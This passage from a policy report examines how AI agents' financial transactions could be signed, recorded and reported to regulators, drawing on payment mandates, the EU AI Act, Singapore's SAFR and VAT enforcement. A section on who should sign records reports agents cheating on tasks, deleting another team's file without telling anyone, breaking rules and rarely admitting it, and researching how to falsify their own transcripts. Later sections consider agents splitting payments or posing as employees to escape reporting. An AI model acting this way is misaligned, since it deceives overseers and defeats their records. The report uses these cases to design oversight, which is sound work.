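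Farley and Gomes Marques also compute the link between records differently. Farley's April version hashes the whole previous record, including its signature, while Gomes Marques leaves the signature out. Software that follows one rule would reject a valid chain built under the other. An authority would have to require a single rule, as tax authorities do when they publish one invoice format.

### Mandates in payment systems

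Payment companies have developed mandates further than records, because a seller or bank has to decide at once whether an agent may pay. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an open-standards industry association, says today's checkouts are designed for a human to be present and offer little evidence of delegated authority. Google has donated its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the alliance. According to PPC Land, the version Google released on 28 April 2026 added support for purchases that agents complete with no person present.

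AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for such a purchase. If the manufacturer used it for the pump, the finance director would first sign an open mandate on a screen that no AI model controls. The mandate sets limits without naming a particular purchase, and it contains the agent's public key. The agent finds the pump, and the supplier signs a description of the order that includes the price. The agent then signs two closed mandates, one for the order and one for the payment, each tied to the supplier's description by a hash. The supplier and the payment companies check these against the finance director's limits. The supplier then returns a signed receipt for the order, and its payment processor returns one for the payment. The agent may reuse the open mandate only if it has received a rejection.

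If the user is present, they see the final order and sign the closed mandates directly. Whether or not the user is present, the mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence in a dispute. They cover much of what an agent transaction record would need, including the agent's authority, the price and the outcome. But the specification leaves open how long anyone must keep them and how an investigator would retrieve them, and it includes no role for a public authority.

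According to the payments company Eco, AP2 also does not establish who the agent is. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does this by adding a signed identity to the agent's web requests. GLEIF reports that Visa's and Mastercard's agent payment schemes have both handled live transactions since December 2025. Mastercard's scheme uses agent-specific payment tokens and a system for proving what the user intended.

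GLEIF's own proposal, the Agent Mandate Credential, is closer to what a business would need. The credential is a signed file that states which actions an agent may take, with which counterparties, up to what amount and for how long. It is the last link in a chain from the company's LEI, through an officer such as the chief financial officer, to the agent. The agent presents the whole chain with a payment instruction. Before paying, the payment provider checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and compares the payment with the limits. These checks would also expose the impostors that Mills warns about.

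The credential remains a proposal. GLEIF has not defined its exact fields, payment providers have no standard way to check it, and it is undecided whether an agent may pass its authority to another agent. GLEIF estimates that a provider can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it already has the current keys and list of revocations, but needs several seconds if it has to look everything up. A provider that relies on stored information to save time may accept a mandate that the company has just revoked.

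### Who would make and sign the record

The agent could write and sign its own record, but an authority would have good reason not to rely on it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaging results from 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan did not measure how often agents write false logs.

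The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them cheated by breaking an explicit rule or going outside the permitted scope. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that during a hacking incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents researched ways to falsify transcripts of their own actions.

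The operator's gateway, the software between the agent and the systems it acts on, such as the manufacturer's bank account, is a better place to make the record. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a prototype in which the agent can only propose an action. The gateway allows or refuses the action and signs the decision, a separate component carries out the action if it is allowed, and a recorder signs the history. Only the component that carries out actions has the necessary passwords and keys, and it must wait for the recorder's signed acknowledgement before acting. An agent that has gone wrong therefore cannot pay without a record or edit the record afterwards. If an authority ran the recorder and could withhold the acknowledgement, this would amount to clearance.

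Rhodes and Kang measured a delay of about 2.7 milliseconds, which added 65.9 per cent to a single action that took 4.1 milliseconds but only 4.4 per cent to a batch of 50 parallel actions. A typical history of eight events took up about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, although storing everything the agent had read could add ten or a hundred times as much. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event in tests that used mostly artificial workloads. Racioppi has published no measurements for Mandato, only a plan to test whether the delay is no more than 5 per cent of a tool's typical running time for 95 per cent of calls.

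These are small prototypes, and Rhodes and Kang ran theirs on one machine. Still, a delay of a few milliseconds would hardly matter for a $40,000 payment. Under clearance, sending the record to an authority and waiting for its answer would probably take much longer than creating the record.

A gateway protects the record from the agent but not from the operator, who owns the gateway and usually holds the keys. The payment provider is more independent, because the manufacturer cannot alter the provider's books. The provider sees the payer, the payee and the amount, but it does not normally know the agent's purpose, the model's version or who approved the purchase. It would also miss a contract or a data transfer that involved no payment.

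GLEIF considers who should check an agent's payment against the rules as it happens, and the same parties could make the record. The buyer's bank already checks for sanctions and money laundering, but banks have been slow to build systems for agents. A company that ran the check itself would keep the most control over its data, but small firms could not afford it. GLEIF also considers payment networks, identity providers and specialised start-ups, and expects different uses to need different arrangements.

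The parties could also each sign part of the record. The gateway would sign the mandate reference, the software version and the policy check, the manager would sign the approval, and the bank would sign the payment. The supplier could sign a record of its own for comparison. AP2 already divides the signatures in a similar way. The manufacturer would then need the bank's help to falsify the amount, but the regulator would still have to trust the manufacturer about the purpose and the software version.

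### What a signature proves

A valid signature on the pump's record proves that someone with the manufacturer's secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Emirdag requires operators to keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware and replace it at least once a year, because a thief with the key could sign records in the manufacturer's name. According to Gomes Marques, a regulator can learn from the chain and its timestamps only whether particular data passed through a particular agent at a particular time.

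A signature does not show that the data is true. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges, whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check of the record will detect it. The manufacturer could sign a record of a pump it never bought, just as A can send SdI a well-formed invoice for timber that does not exist. Emirdag notes that an outside custodian does not help if it colludes with the operator. A true record can also describe a bad decision. Rhodes and Kang point out that if the mandate allows a harmful action, the record of that action will pass every test.

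Signatures do not prove completeness either. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder can protect only the events that reach it. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured every expected model and tool call, but on average only 65 per cent of the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced. If the purchasing agent had bought a second pump through an account outside the gateway, the chain would still run from 1 to 3 with every link intact and every signature valid.

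## Which transactions would be reported, to whom and under what law

No known law in the EU, the United States, Singapore or China requires the manufacturer to tell an authority how its agent came to buy the $40,000 pump. In Italy the supplier's invoice would reach the tax agency, but it would not mention the agent. Some laws and official guides call for firms to keep logs of what AI systems do, and some require a report after serious harm. A duty to report agents' transactions would have to build on these.

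### Logs and incident reports under the EU's AI Act

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and trace how the system worked. It sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, the logs must suit the system's purpose, which leaves the provider (the company that develops the system) much of the choice about what to record.

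*Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, which would usually include an agent's operator. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Under *Article 21*, an authority can see a provider's logs only after making a reasoned request.

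Providers must, however, report serious incidents without being asked. *Article 73* allows at most 15 days from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, and the authority must act within seven days of being notified. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. Incident reporting depends on someone recognising the harm.

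Most of these duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment by the European Parliament and Council, postponed the rules on logs and deployers to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems were postponed. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether replacing the model behind an agent would count.

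The Act would also miss many agents altogether. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of stand-alone high-risk uses. An agent that buys spare parts for a factory would normally fall outside all of them, however much it spends.

### Rules and guidance elsewhere

In the United States, FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, oversees brokers. According to Rhodes and Kang, FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 was the first to set out considerations on supervision, record-keeping, testing and monitoring for AI agents. They discuss these considerations alongside existing rules that require brokers to supervise their business and preserve their records. The broker holds the records, and examiners see them during an inspection or on request.

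US banks have less guidance on AI agents. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, note that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies revised their guidance on banks' models in April 2026 but excluded agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Their experience suggests that a duty to keep logs may achieve little by itself. After they deployed agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product, an internal audit found that nobody could match the logs of the agents' actions to the applicants' cases.

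California's and New York's laws on AI incidents cover developers of the most capable models and would not apply to a manufacturer whose agent overpaid for a pump. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting.

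Singapore has gone furthest in describing how to check each of an AI agent's actions before it happens. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), working with banks and technology companies, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the agent must state what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Software then checks that the agent is in the institution's register and compares the action with the institution's rules and the customer's mandate. It blocks the action, refers it to a person, allows it, or allows it but flags it for monitoring. Each decision is recorded in a log that nobody can edit without being detected.

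This is structured like clearance, except that the bank takes the authority's place. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders, credit approvals, regulatory filings and insurance claims among the actions SAFR is meant for. It describes SAFR as a reference model that institutions adapt to their own systems. The institution therefore keeps the log. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) adds that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

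China's published guides put more weight on registration. In a 2026 guide, the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central platform for registering agents, according to a report from an international meeting of AI safety researchers in Singapore (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Users could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificate. In a separate framework, a Chinese standards committee asks operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. The platform would provide the kind of register that the UK lacks, though a register shows which agents may act without recording what they have done.

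None of these texts is known to require a continuous flow of records to an authority.

| Rule or guide | Who holds the record | When an authority sees it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | Provider and deployer | On a reasoned request to the provider |
| AI Act, serious incidents | Provider, which investigates and reports | Within 2, 10 or 15 days of awareness |
| FINRA's report and US broker rules | Broker | At an inspection or on request |
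| California and New York | Developer of the model | Within 15 days or 72 hours of an incident; 24 hours in California if life is at risk |
| Singapore's SAFR | Financial institution | SAFR sets no duty to send it |
| Chinese guides | Operator keeps logs; a central platform would hold registrations | Registration details on enquiry; no known duty to transmit logs |

### What counts as one transaction

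An invoice is easy to report because it has a legal definition, a standard form and one obvious recipient, the tax authority. An "agent action" has no legal definition, and proposals for recording what agents do differ in the basic unit they use.

Rhodes and Kang record events. In their example, an agent that looks up two weeks of a company's share price produces four main events, even though it buys nothing. They separate out the events that change stored data or affect something outside the system, and reporting only those would remove most of the noise. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, start from the result instead. They work on software development, where several sessions with an agent may contribute to one change in a program, and they sign a single record that links those sessions to the finished change. The change often has no identifier yet when the first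 session begins.

The purchasing agent might likewise read the specification in one session, compare offers in another and pay in a third. A regulator would care about the payment, so the result seems the better unit to report, with the earlier steps available on request. This unit is harder to apply when several agents produce a decision together. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, one agent fetches documents, another reasons about them and a third combines the results, so a record of the last step alone would not explain why an applicant was refused credit.

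Securities orders avoid this difficulty because they already have a legal definition, a standard form and an authority that supervises them. EU investment firms must report each completed trade to their regulator by the end of the next working day, in a fixed format that includes a field for the algorithm that took the investment decision. A regulator could add the mandate and the model's version to that report without defining an "agent action". Payments are a weaker case. Banks use standard messages for them, but there is usually no single authority that receives them all, so the law would have to choose one. The difficulty remains for contracts and transfers of data, which have no equivalent of an invoice.

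### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the law required a record of any transaction above $10,000 made by an agent. The gateway could apply this test without judgement, and the pump transaction would meet it. But the amount can be a poor guide to harm. The contract in *RAILS* that gives away an indemnity might have a modest price, and a file of patients' records may have no price.

Irreversibility is closer to the reason for stopping an action beforehand. Bengio and colleagues list approval gates for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. According to Treblle, a software company, reversibility is one of five factors SAFR uses to decide how to treat an action. Customers can often dispute a card payment for months, but banks can seldom recall an instant transfer. An investor can sell shares bought by mistake, perhaps at a loss. A bank can weigh such differences case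 by case, but a legal duty has to be predictable, so the law would probably need a list of actions that count as irreversible, such as instant transfers, the deletion of records and the disclosure of personal data. "Unusual" would be harder to define in a statute, since only the operator knows what is normal for its agent.

Choosing which transactions to report by sector is practical because banks, brokers and hospitals already have regulators that know who they are. It works less well for an agent with no obvious regulator, such as one that does a factory's purchasing, although the factory's bank does have a regulator.

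These tests could be combined. The sector would determine which authority receives the record, irreversibility would determine whether the agent must wait for approval, and a minimum amount would exclude small transactions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recommends a similar grading for evidence inside a firm. Routine messages between agents stay in local storage, and the firm secures them in periodic batches. Events such as data transfers, human approvals, changes to access rights and exceptions to policy may need to be handled individually and at once. Brömme's reasons are cost, noise and privacy, and all three would matter more if the records went to a government.

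### Preventing agents from splitting transactions

If only transactions above $10,000 had to be reported, an agent could avoid reporting a $40,000 payment by splitting it into five payments of $8,000. US rules on cash have long dealt with this problem. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must treat several on the same day as one if they know that they were made by or for the same person. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime.

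The criminal offence would be hard to apply to agents because it depends on a person's purpose. An agent might split a purchase because small payments go through faster, without being told to. Gray Swan's findings on cheating make this a realistic worry. A rule based only on the payments' combined amount would not depend on intent.

It is hard to decide which payments to add up. If the rule covers payments to one supplier over 30 days, the second payment of $8,000 brings the total to $16,000 and the gateway reports both, but the agent could still avoid reporting by spreading its payments across five suppliers. If the rule covers everything that an operator's agents spend, a large company would pass $10,000 within minutes each morning, and the threshold would no longer exclude anything. The period matters too. The US Justice Department's 2025 rule on sending Americans' bulk personal data to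 countries such as China adds up transfers between the same parties over 12 months, which is sensible for data because copies accumulate.

Adding up works less well under clearance. By the time the second payment crosses the line, the first $8,000 has gone.

A regulator could avoid this by applying the threshold to the mandate's total. The finance director's mandate allows $200,000 in total, so every purchase under it would be reportable however the agent divided the spending. The authority would also know the limit before the agent spent anything. An operator could issue dozens of small mandates instead, but a company officer would have to sign each one, and having so many would look suspicious. The drawback is that this approach would create more records, because a $1,200 box of seals bought under the same mandate would also be reportable. The gateway could send such small purchases in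 a daily batch.

### One authority or several

Firms that report AI incidents in the EU may have to deal with several authorities, whereas Italian firms send their invoices to one platform. Suppose attackers take over an energy company's agent through a flaw in its software and use it to disrupt supply. If the agent is a high-risk system, its provider reports under Article 73 to a national authority or, in some cases, to the EU's AI Office. Brömme describes two further regimes that could apply. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, the energy company must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the software's manufacturer has had the same two deadlines since September 2026 for flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The regimes have different reporting thresholds and recipients.

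A single authority for agents' transactions would need only one format and one register of operators. It could also look for faulty model updates across sectors, such as in banks and hospitals at once. But it would hold a very large amount of sensitive data, and its staff would have to understand securities, medicine and many other fields. Sector regulators already have the expertise and legal powers, but each would see only part of what a faulty model did.

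A shared entry point would be a reasonable compromise. The operator would send each record once, in one format, and the entry point would forward it to whichever regulator was entitled to it. The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025 for incident reports under several EU laws on cybersecurity and data. The entry point could forward records without keeping their contents. To spot a faulty update across sectors, it might need only the model's version, the type of transaction and whether something went wrong.

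### Agents that act across borders

Suppose the manufacturer is German, the agent's model runs on servers in Ireland and the pump's supplier is in Singapore. Under Article 73, incident reports go to the country where the incident occurred, which may be hard to establish for software. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance uses the deployer's business location if the place is unknown. For transactions, the operator's home country would be better as the default than as a fallback, because it does not change from one purchase to the next and the authority there can fine the operator.

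It fails when the operator is in a country with no such rule. A German regulator could do little about a foreign operator whose agent buys from a German firm, but it could require the German firm or its bank to report the transaction. It would then have a regulated firm to hold responsible, wherever the agent is. Singapore is moving towards checks on agents at the bank. Goh (2026) reports in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will develop a common "know your agent" protocol, which financial institutions can use to check the identity and authority of customers' agents. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions must also answer for AI that outside companies supply or run for them.

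Prior approval by two countries would be much harder to operate than reporting to both. One authority might approve a payment that the other rejects, or respond hours after the other. The EU's plan for cross-border invoices avoids this by requiring only reports. A workable rule for agents might let only the operator's home authority approve payments and send the other country a copy of the report.

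### Four cases

**A large payment.** The payment for the pump can suitably be reported after it is made, provided the record arrives within moments. There is a good case for checking the payment before the money leaves, since the bank may be unable to recall it. But an authority's computers could confirm only that the operator is registered, the mandate is valid and the amount is within the mandate's limit. The bank could check the same things under GLEIF's proposal, and it knows the customer. The authority would know no better than the bank whether the factory needed a pump. Its approval would help only if it had information the bank lacked, such as an order suspending a faulty model at every operator. Even then, the authority could send banks a list of suspended agents instead of examining each payment.

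**A securities order.** Prices can move in milliseconds, so waiting for an authority could change what the order costs. The broker is again better placed to stop the order. A US rule from 2010 already requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a client's credit limit or with obvious errors. In *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, Tan (2026) reports the former head of Singapore's regulator as arguing that an agent should not have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager. The broker's software could enforce such limits before the order goes out. Regulators could then rely on later reporting. EU firms already report trades this way, and the US audit trail also covers orders. The next-day deadline is adequate for investigating market abuse but far too late to stop a repeated mistake, so the broker's controls matter more here than the speed of the report.

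**A change to a patient's prescription.** If an agent doubles a patient's dose, the harm may be permanent, so a doctor or pharmacist with access to the patient's history should approve the change first. An authority would need the same history to make a useful decision, and collecting it for every prescription would expose the whole population's health information. The hospital should instead keep the signed record, including the clinician's approval, and report to the authority only when a patient is harmed. Where the agent is a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device rules already cover injuries to patients. Routine reporting does suit drugs with a high risk of abuse, because US states already collect records of when pharmacies dispense them, and a field identifying the agent would add little to what the states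 know about patients.

The case for prior approval is strongest for **bulk transfers of personal data**, because nobody can recover a million people's records once the recipient has copied them, and a transfer on that scale can usually wait a day. In China, since March 2024, a company has generally had to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before sending abroad the personal data of a million people, or sensitive data on 10,000, in a calendar year. The approval covers an arrangement with a particular recipient for up to three years, so the company does not need a new one for each file.

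The same approach would suit agents. The authority would approve the recipient, the purpose, the type of data and the maximum number of people covered, and the operator would put those limits in the agent's mandate. The gateway would then report each transfer as it happened, giving the number of people covered and a hash of the file, but not the data itself. A transfer to a new recipient would need new approval first.

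## How an authority would notice missing records

Whichever transactions the law covers, the authority has to notice when a record is missing. An intact chain of records would not reveal a purchase made outside the gateway. Tax authorities have a similar problem with sales that are never invoiced, but VAT gives business buyers a reason to insist on an invoice.

### Why a business buyer wants the invoice

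If A sold B the timber without an invoice, A would save 20 in VAT and B would lose a credit of the same amount. A would have to pay B the full 20 to get it to agree, so A would gain nothing from the deal.

The calculation changes if B sells the table off the books to a consumer, who has no credit to lose. B no longer needs its own credit, because it isn't going to pay the tax on the table. A and B can leave both sales out of their books and share the 30 that the state should have received. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) argues that this kind of collusion has to start with a firm that can evade on its own, typically at the final sale, and then spread to its suppliers.

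Pomeranz tested the theory in two experiments with the Chilean tax authority. Most firms in Chile kept handwritten books, which the authority could read only during an audit. In the larger experiment, which began in December 2008, the authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, saying that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms got no letter. Over the four months after each mailing, the warning raised the median VAT payment by 7.6 per cent. The authority also sent 18,519 other firms a letter about its website, which made no measurable difference, so the increase came from the threat of an audit.

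If invoices already discouraged evasion between firms, the warning should mainly have changed what firms reported about sales to consumers. Pomeranz found this pattern among 133,156 firms that sold to both consumers and other firms. The warning raised by 1.33 percentage points the share of firms reporting more consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. The corresponding increase for sales to other firms was 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. This evidence is indirect because the two types of sale differ in other ways, so Pomeranz also looked for direct evidence of the mechanism.

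For the second experiment, the authority picked 5,600 very small firms whose tax returns looked suspicious and told a random half of them that an audit was coming. It audited only about 27 per cent of the 5,600, partly because of an earthquake, and took the names of suppliers and customers from the audited firms' books. Suppliers of the warned firms became about 4 percentage points more likely than the other suppliers to declare more VAT than a year earlier. The warned firms' customers showed no significant change. A firm that expects an audit wants proper invoices for its purchases, and those invoices make it harder for its suppliers to hide sales.

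These suppliers had always been under the same VAT rules, but they declared more only once one of their customers faced a possible audit. Pomeranz therefore considers the usual term for this property of VAT, "self-enforcement", misleading.

Two other papers differ on how much the mechanism achieves. Waseem (2018), in *Information, Asymmetric Incentives, Or Withholding?*, finds that Pakistani firms already paying VAT reported significantly higher sales as the government extended the tax to other stages of production. Shah, a researcher at Oxford and at Pakistan's tax authority, finds that cross-matching, audits and recovering unpaid tax fail to deter evasion in developing countries, but that real-time, risk-based enforcement is effective. Both could be right, because buyers' demand for invoices can raise reported sales while leaving a lot of evasion.

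### Giving consumers a reason to ask

In 2007 the Brazilian state of São Paulo set out to give consumers a reason to get their purchases reported, as business buyers already had. Its finance secretary put evasion at about 60 per cent of retail sales. Under the state's Nota Fiscal Paulista programme, shoppers who gave their tax number at the till shared 30 per cent of the VAT the shop paid, or about 1 per cent of the purchase price on average. Every $50 of spending also earned a ticket in a monthly lottery, which had about 1.5 million prizes, mostly of $5 to $25. Shoppers could check online whether the shop had reported their receipts and complain if it had not.

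Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, compared shops with wholesalers, which the programme affected less because they sell mostly to firms. The two groups' reported revenue had moved together until the programme began. Over the next four years, the programme raised shops' reported revenue by at least 21 per cent. Shops also claimed more expenses, which reduced the gain, but tax revenue still rose by 9.3 per cent after subtracting the cost of the rewards.

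A shop could still have offered customers a discount to go without a receipt, but it would have had to make that deal repeatedly, and any customer could have reported it afterwards. The programme had more effect in trades with many customers and small purchases, as Naritomi expected. By the end of 2011, some 135,000 people had filed 1.15 million complaints. Shops reported 7 per cent more receipts after the first complaint against them.

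### What cross-matching misses

Waseem divides VAT evasion into three kinds. In one-sided evasion, one party reports the sale and the other does not. In collusive evasion, both parties hide the sale or report the same false amount. The third kind covers invoices for goods that nobody supplied, and sellers who collect the VAT and vanish. The table applies the three kinds to the timber.

| Kind of evasion | VAT that A reports | VAT that B deducts | Do the records match? |
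|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided: A hides the sale | 0 | 20 | No |
| Collusive: A and B both hide it | 0 | 0 | Yes, since neither firm reports anything |
| Invented supply or vanishing seller | 20, which A never pays | 20 | Yes |

Where the records match, officials have to carry out an audit to find the evasion, though the transaction data may help them.

Evasion by only one party to a transaction causes a mismatch between the two parties' reports, but it is still hard to pick out if honest mistakes cause mismatches too. Since 2012, Uganda has required every VAT-registered firm to submit a monthly list of its sales to other registered firms and its purchases from them, so the authority should receive two reports of each transaction. In *Strategic or Confused Firms?*, Almunia, Hjort and colleagues compared these reports for 2013 to 2016, when Uganda had 22,388 such firms. The monthly totals that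 sellers and buyers reported for their trade with each other differed in 79 per cent of cases, not counting differences of up to about 30 cents or cases where a matching report arrived a month or two late.

The seller reported less than the buyer in 47 per cent of cases, as expected from firms trying to save tax. In 32 per cent the buyer reported less, which tends to raise somebody's tax bill. Almunia and colleagues estimate that a quarter of firms consistently made mistakes at their own expense. Importers' customs declarations matched their own VAT returns only 53 per cent of the time. Misreporting by all firms, honest or not, cost Uganda about $384 million over the period.

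The data cover 3.37 million monthly pairs, so there were about 2.7 million mismatches in four years, or more than 55,000 a month. Waseem warns that errors on this scale can overwhelm an authority, because its staff spend their time reconciling figures instead of pursuing fraud. Chile's authority kept the work manageable by writing only to the taxpayers with the largest discrepancies, about 50,000 a year. It withheld any refund until they had explained or corrected the discrepancies.

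Software would write the records of agents' transactions, so they should contain fewer typing errors. But 84 per cent of Uganda's mismatches arose because one of the two firms had reported nothing, which better software would not prevent. The ICTD describes the same problem in Rwanda after the government introduced electronic billing machines. Agents' records would also produce innocent mismatches, for instance if the supplier reported one order for $40,000 and the manufacturer reported two part-payments. Including the same order number in both records would resolve many of these.

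### Who would want an agent's transaction on record

Nobody in the pump purchase has B's motive. The supplier gets its $40,000 whether or not the manufacturer tells a regulator that an agent placed the order. The manufacturer would want a record if the supplier sent the wrong pump, but might not want one if the agent had broken the law. According to the ICTD, some Rwandan firms that say they have adopted e-invoicing issue electronic invoices only when a customer demands one. An agent's counterparty would have no reason to demand a record.

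The law could require the supplier to report the sale too, so that the authority could compare the two reports. But the supplier would have to know that its customer was an agent, and would gain little from the extra work. São Paulo gave shops' customers a reason to take part by paying them. This depended on shops having many customers, any of whom might complain. An agent that buys from thousands of shops would have thousands of possible witnesses, but if two companies' agents trade mainly with each other, only a few employees might know about the transactions.

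A regulator could try four other methods: receipts signed by the supplier, payments that require a record number, unbroken serial numbers, and legal or insurance rights that depend on a record.

### Receipts signed by the receiving side

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service an agent deals with should make the record. To buy the pump, the agent would present the supplier's system with an authorisation token, a signed file showing that the agent may act for the manufacturer. The supplier would process the order and sign a receipt with its own key. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the manufacturer could read it, and post it to a public log. The manufacturer could later find all such receipts by searching for a code computed from the token. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds.

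Figuera aims to protect an agent's owner from a faulty agent or a dishonest company that runs it. A regulator would also have to guard against the owner. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well, so the regulator could read it without the owner's help, but has not built this. If the manufacturer then failed to report the pump purchase, the regulator could discover the omission from the supplier's receipt. The basic receipt contains hashes of the order and the response but not the price, so the supplier would have to add the price before an authority could cross-match it.

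An agent can avoid leaving receipts by using only services that don't issue them. Figuera acknowledges that an empty log looks the same whether the agent did nothing or acted elsewhere. If the agent logs in with the maintenance manager's password, it presents no token, and the supplier assumes a person placed the order. An agent with an unregistered token would get receipts, but the regulator would not know which code to search for. The supplier could also agree to issue no receipt, although the payment processor and the delivery company might still issue theirs.

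The log can also give an incomplete answer. If it holds twenty receipts and returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check. Figuera suggests using several logs, downloading a whole log and searching it, or making the log's operator sign a statement that its answer is complete. Figuera also sketches "heartbeat" receipts, which certain services would send every few seconds even if the agent did nothing. A gap in these would suggest that someone was blocking receipts, but a purchase from a shop that doesn't send heartbeats would cause no gap.

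According to Figuera, no service had adopted the system by 2026, because none had a reason to. One of Figuera's suggestions for changing this is to let payments settle only for services that issue receipts.

### Payments that need a record number

Banks could refuse an agent's payment unless it quoted the number of a record that the authority had received. The supplier would then want the record, much as B wants an invoice, because it wouldn't be paid without one. Poland's 2027 rule on quoting invoice numbers is weaker, because it doesn't make banks refuse a transfer. A bank enforcing the stricter requirement would need to check the amount and the payee as well as the number. Otherwise the manufacturer could report a $400 purchase and use its number for a $40,000 payment, or use one number twice.

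This method would stop an unreported payment instead of exposing it afterwards, but only if the bank knew that an agent was paying. An agent using a manager's online banking login looks like the manager to the bank. Poland's rule avoids this problem because it applies whether a person or a program starts the transfer. A regulator could copy it by requiring every business transfer above the threshold to carry either a record number or a declaration that a person made the payment. An operator that hid its agent would then have to lie to its bank, which would leave evidence. The declaration would add a step to every large payment that a person makes. The rule would not cover contracts and data transfers that involve no payment, and payments from an unregistered foreign account or a cryptocurrency wallet could still avoid it.

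### Unbroken serial numbers

Chile's tax authority stamped and numbered firms' receipts in advance, and a firm had to explain any missing number at an audit. A regulator could likewise give each registered agent a series of numbers for the gateway to use in order. If records 1 and 3 arrived without record 2, the regulator could automatically request the missing record at once. This would expose an operator that deleted a record before sending it, which Waseem notes is possible even under compulsory e-invoicing. Missing records at the end of the series would leave no gap, so the operator would also have to report its latest number every day, including days when the agent did nothing.

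However, a sale made without a receipt uses no serial number, so it leaves no gap in the series. Chilean firms already had numbered receipts when Pomeranz's letters prompted them to report more sales to consumers. In São Paulo, tills that printed serial codes were already widespread when the finance secretary put evasion at 60 per cent. An agent that buys outside the gateway, by posing as an employee or using an unregistered account, would likewise leave no gap. Some gaps would also have innocent causes, such as the software crashing after it assigned a number.

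### Contracts and insurance that depend on a record

The closest equivalent to B's input credit would be a legal right that depended on the record. If courts refused to enforce an agent's contract without a record, a supplier expecting $40,000 for the pump would ask for the record number before shipping it. Any missing record would come to light when one side sued the other.

But the manufacturer could abuse such a rule. If it found a cheaper pump the next day, it could withhold the record and back out of the contract. Taking the right to sue only from the manufacturer would prevent this, but would also remove the supplier's reason to ask for a record. The rule could avoid both problems by letting the supplier file the missing record itself and keep its claim, much as Italian buyers can submit a missing invoice.

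The rule would have little effect where the supplier took payment in advance, since the two sides might never need to go to court. It would also be unfair to a supplier that had honestly mistaken the agent for a person. Courts would probably have to limit the rule to suppliers who knew, or should have known, that they were dealing with an agent, and some suppliers would then deliberately avoid finding out.

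Insurance would give the operator its own reason to report. An insurer could refuse to cover losses from any agent transaction that the operator had not reported within, say, five minutes. The operator can't tell in advance which purchase will go wrong, so it would want to report all of them. Without the deadline, it could wait for a loss and report only that transaction. The insurer would discover an omission only when the operator made a claim, and the operator might say that an employee, rather than the agent, had placed the order. If an agent harmed other people but the operator lost nothing, the operator might never make a claim.

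### Finding undeclared agents

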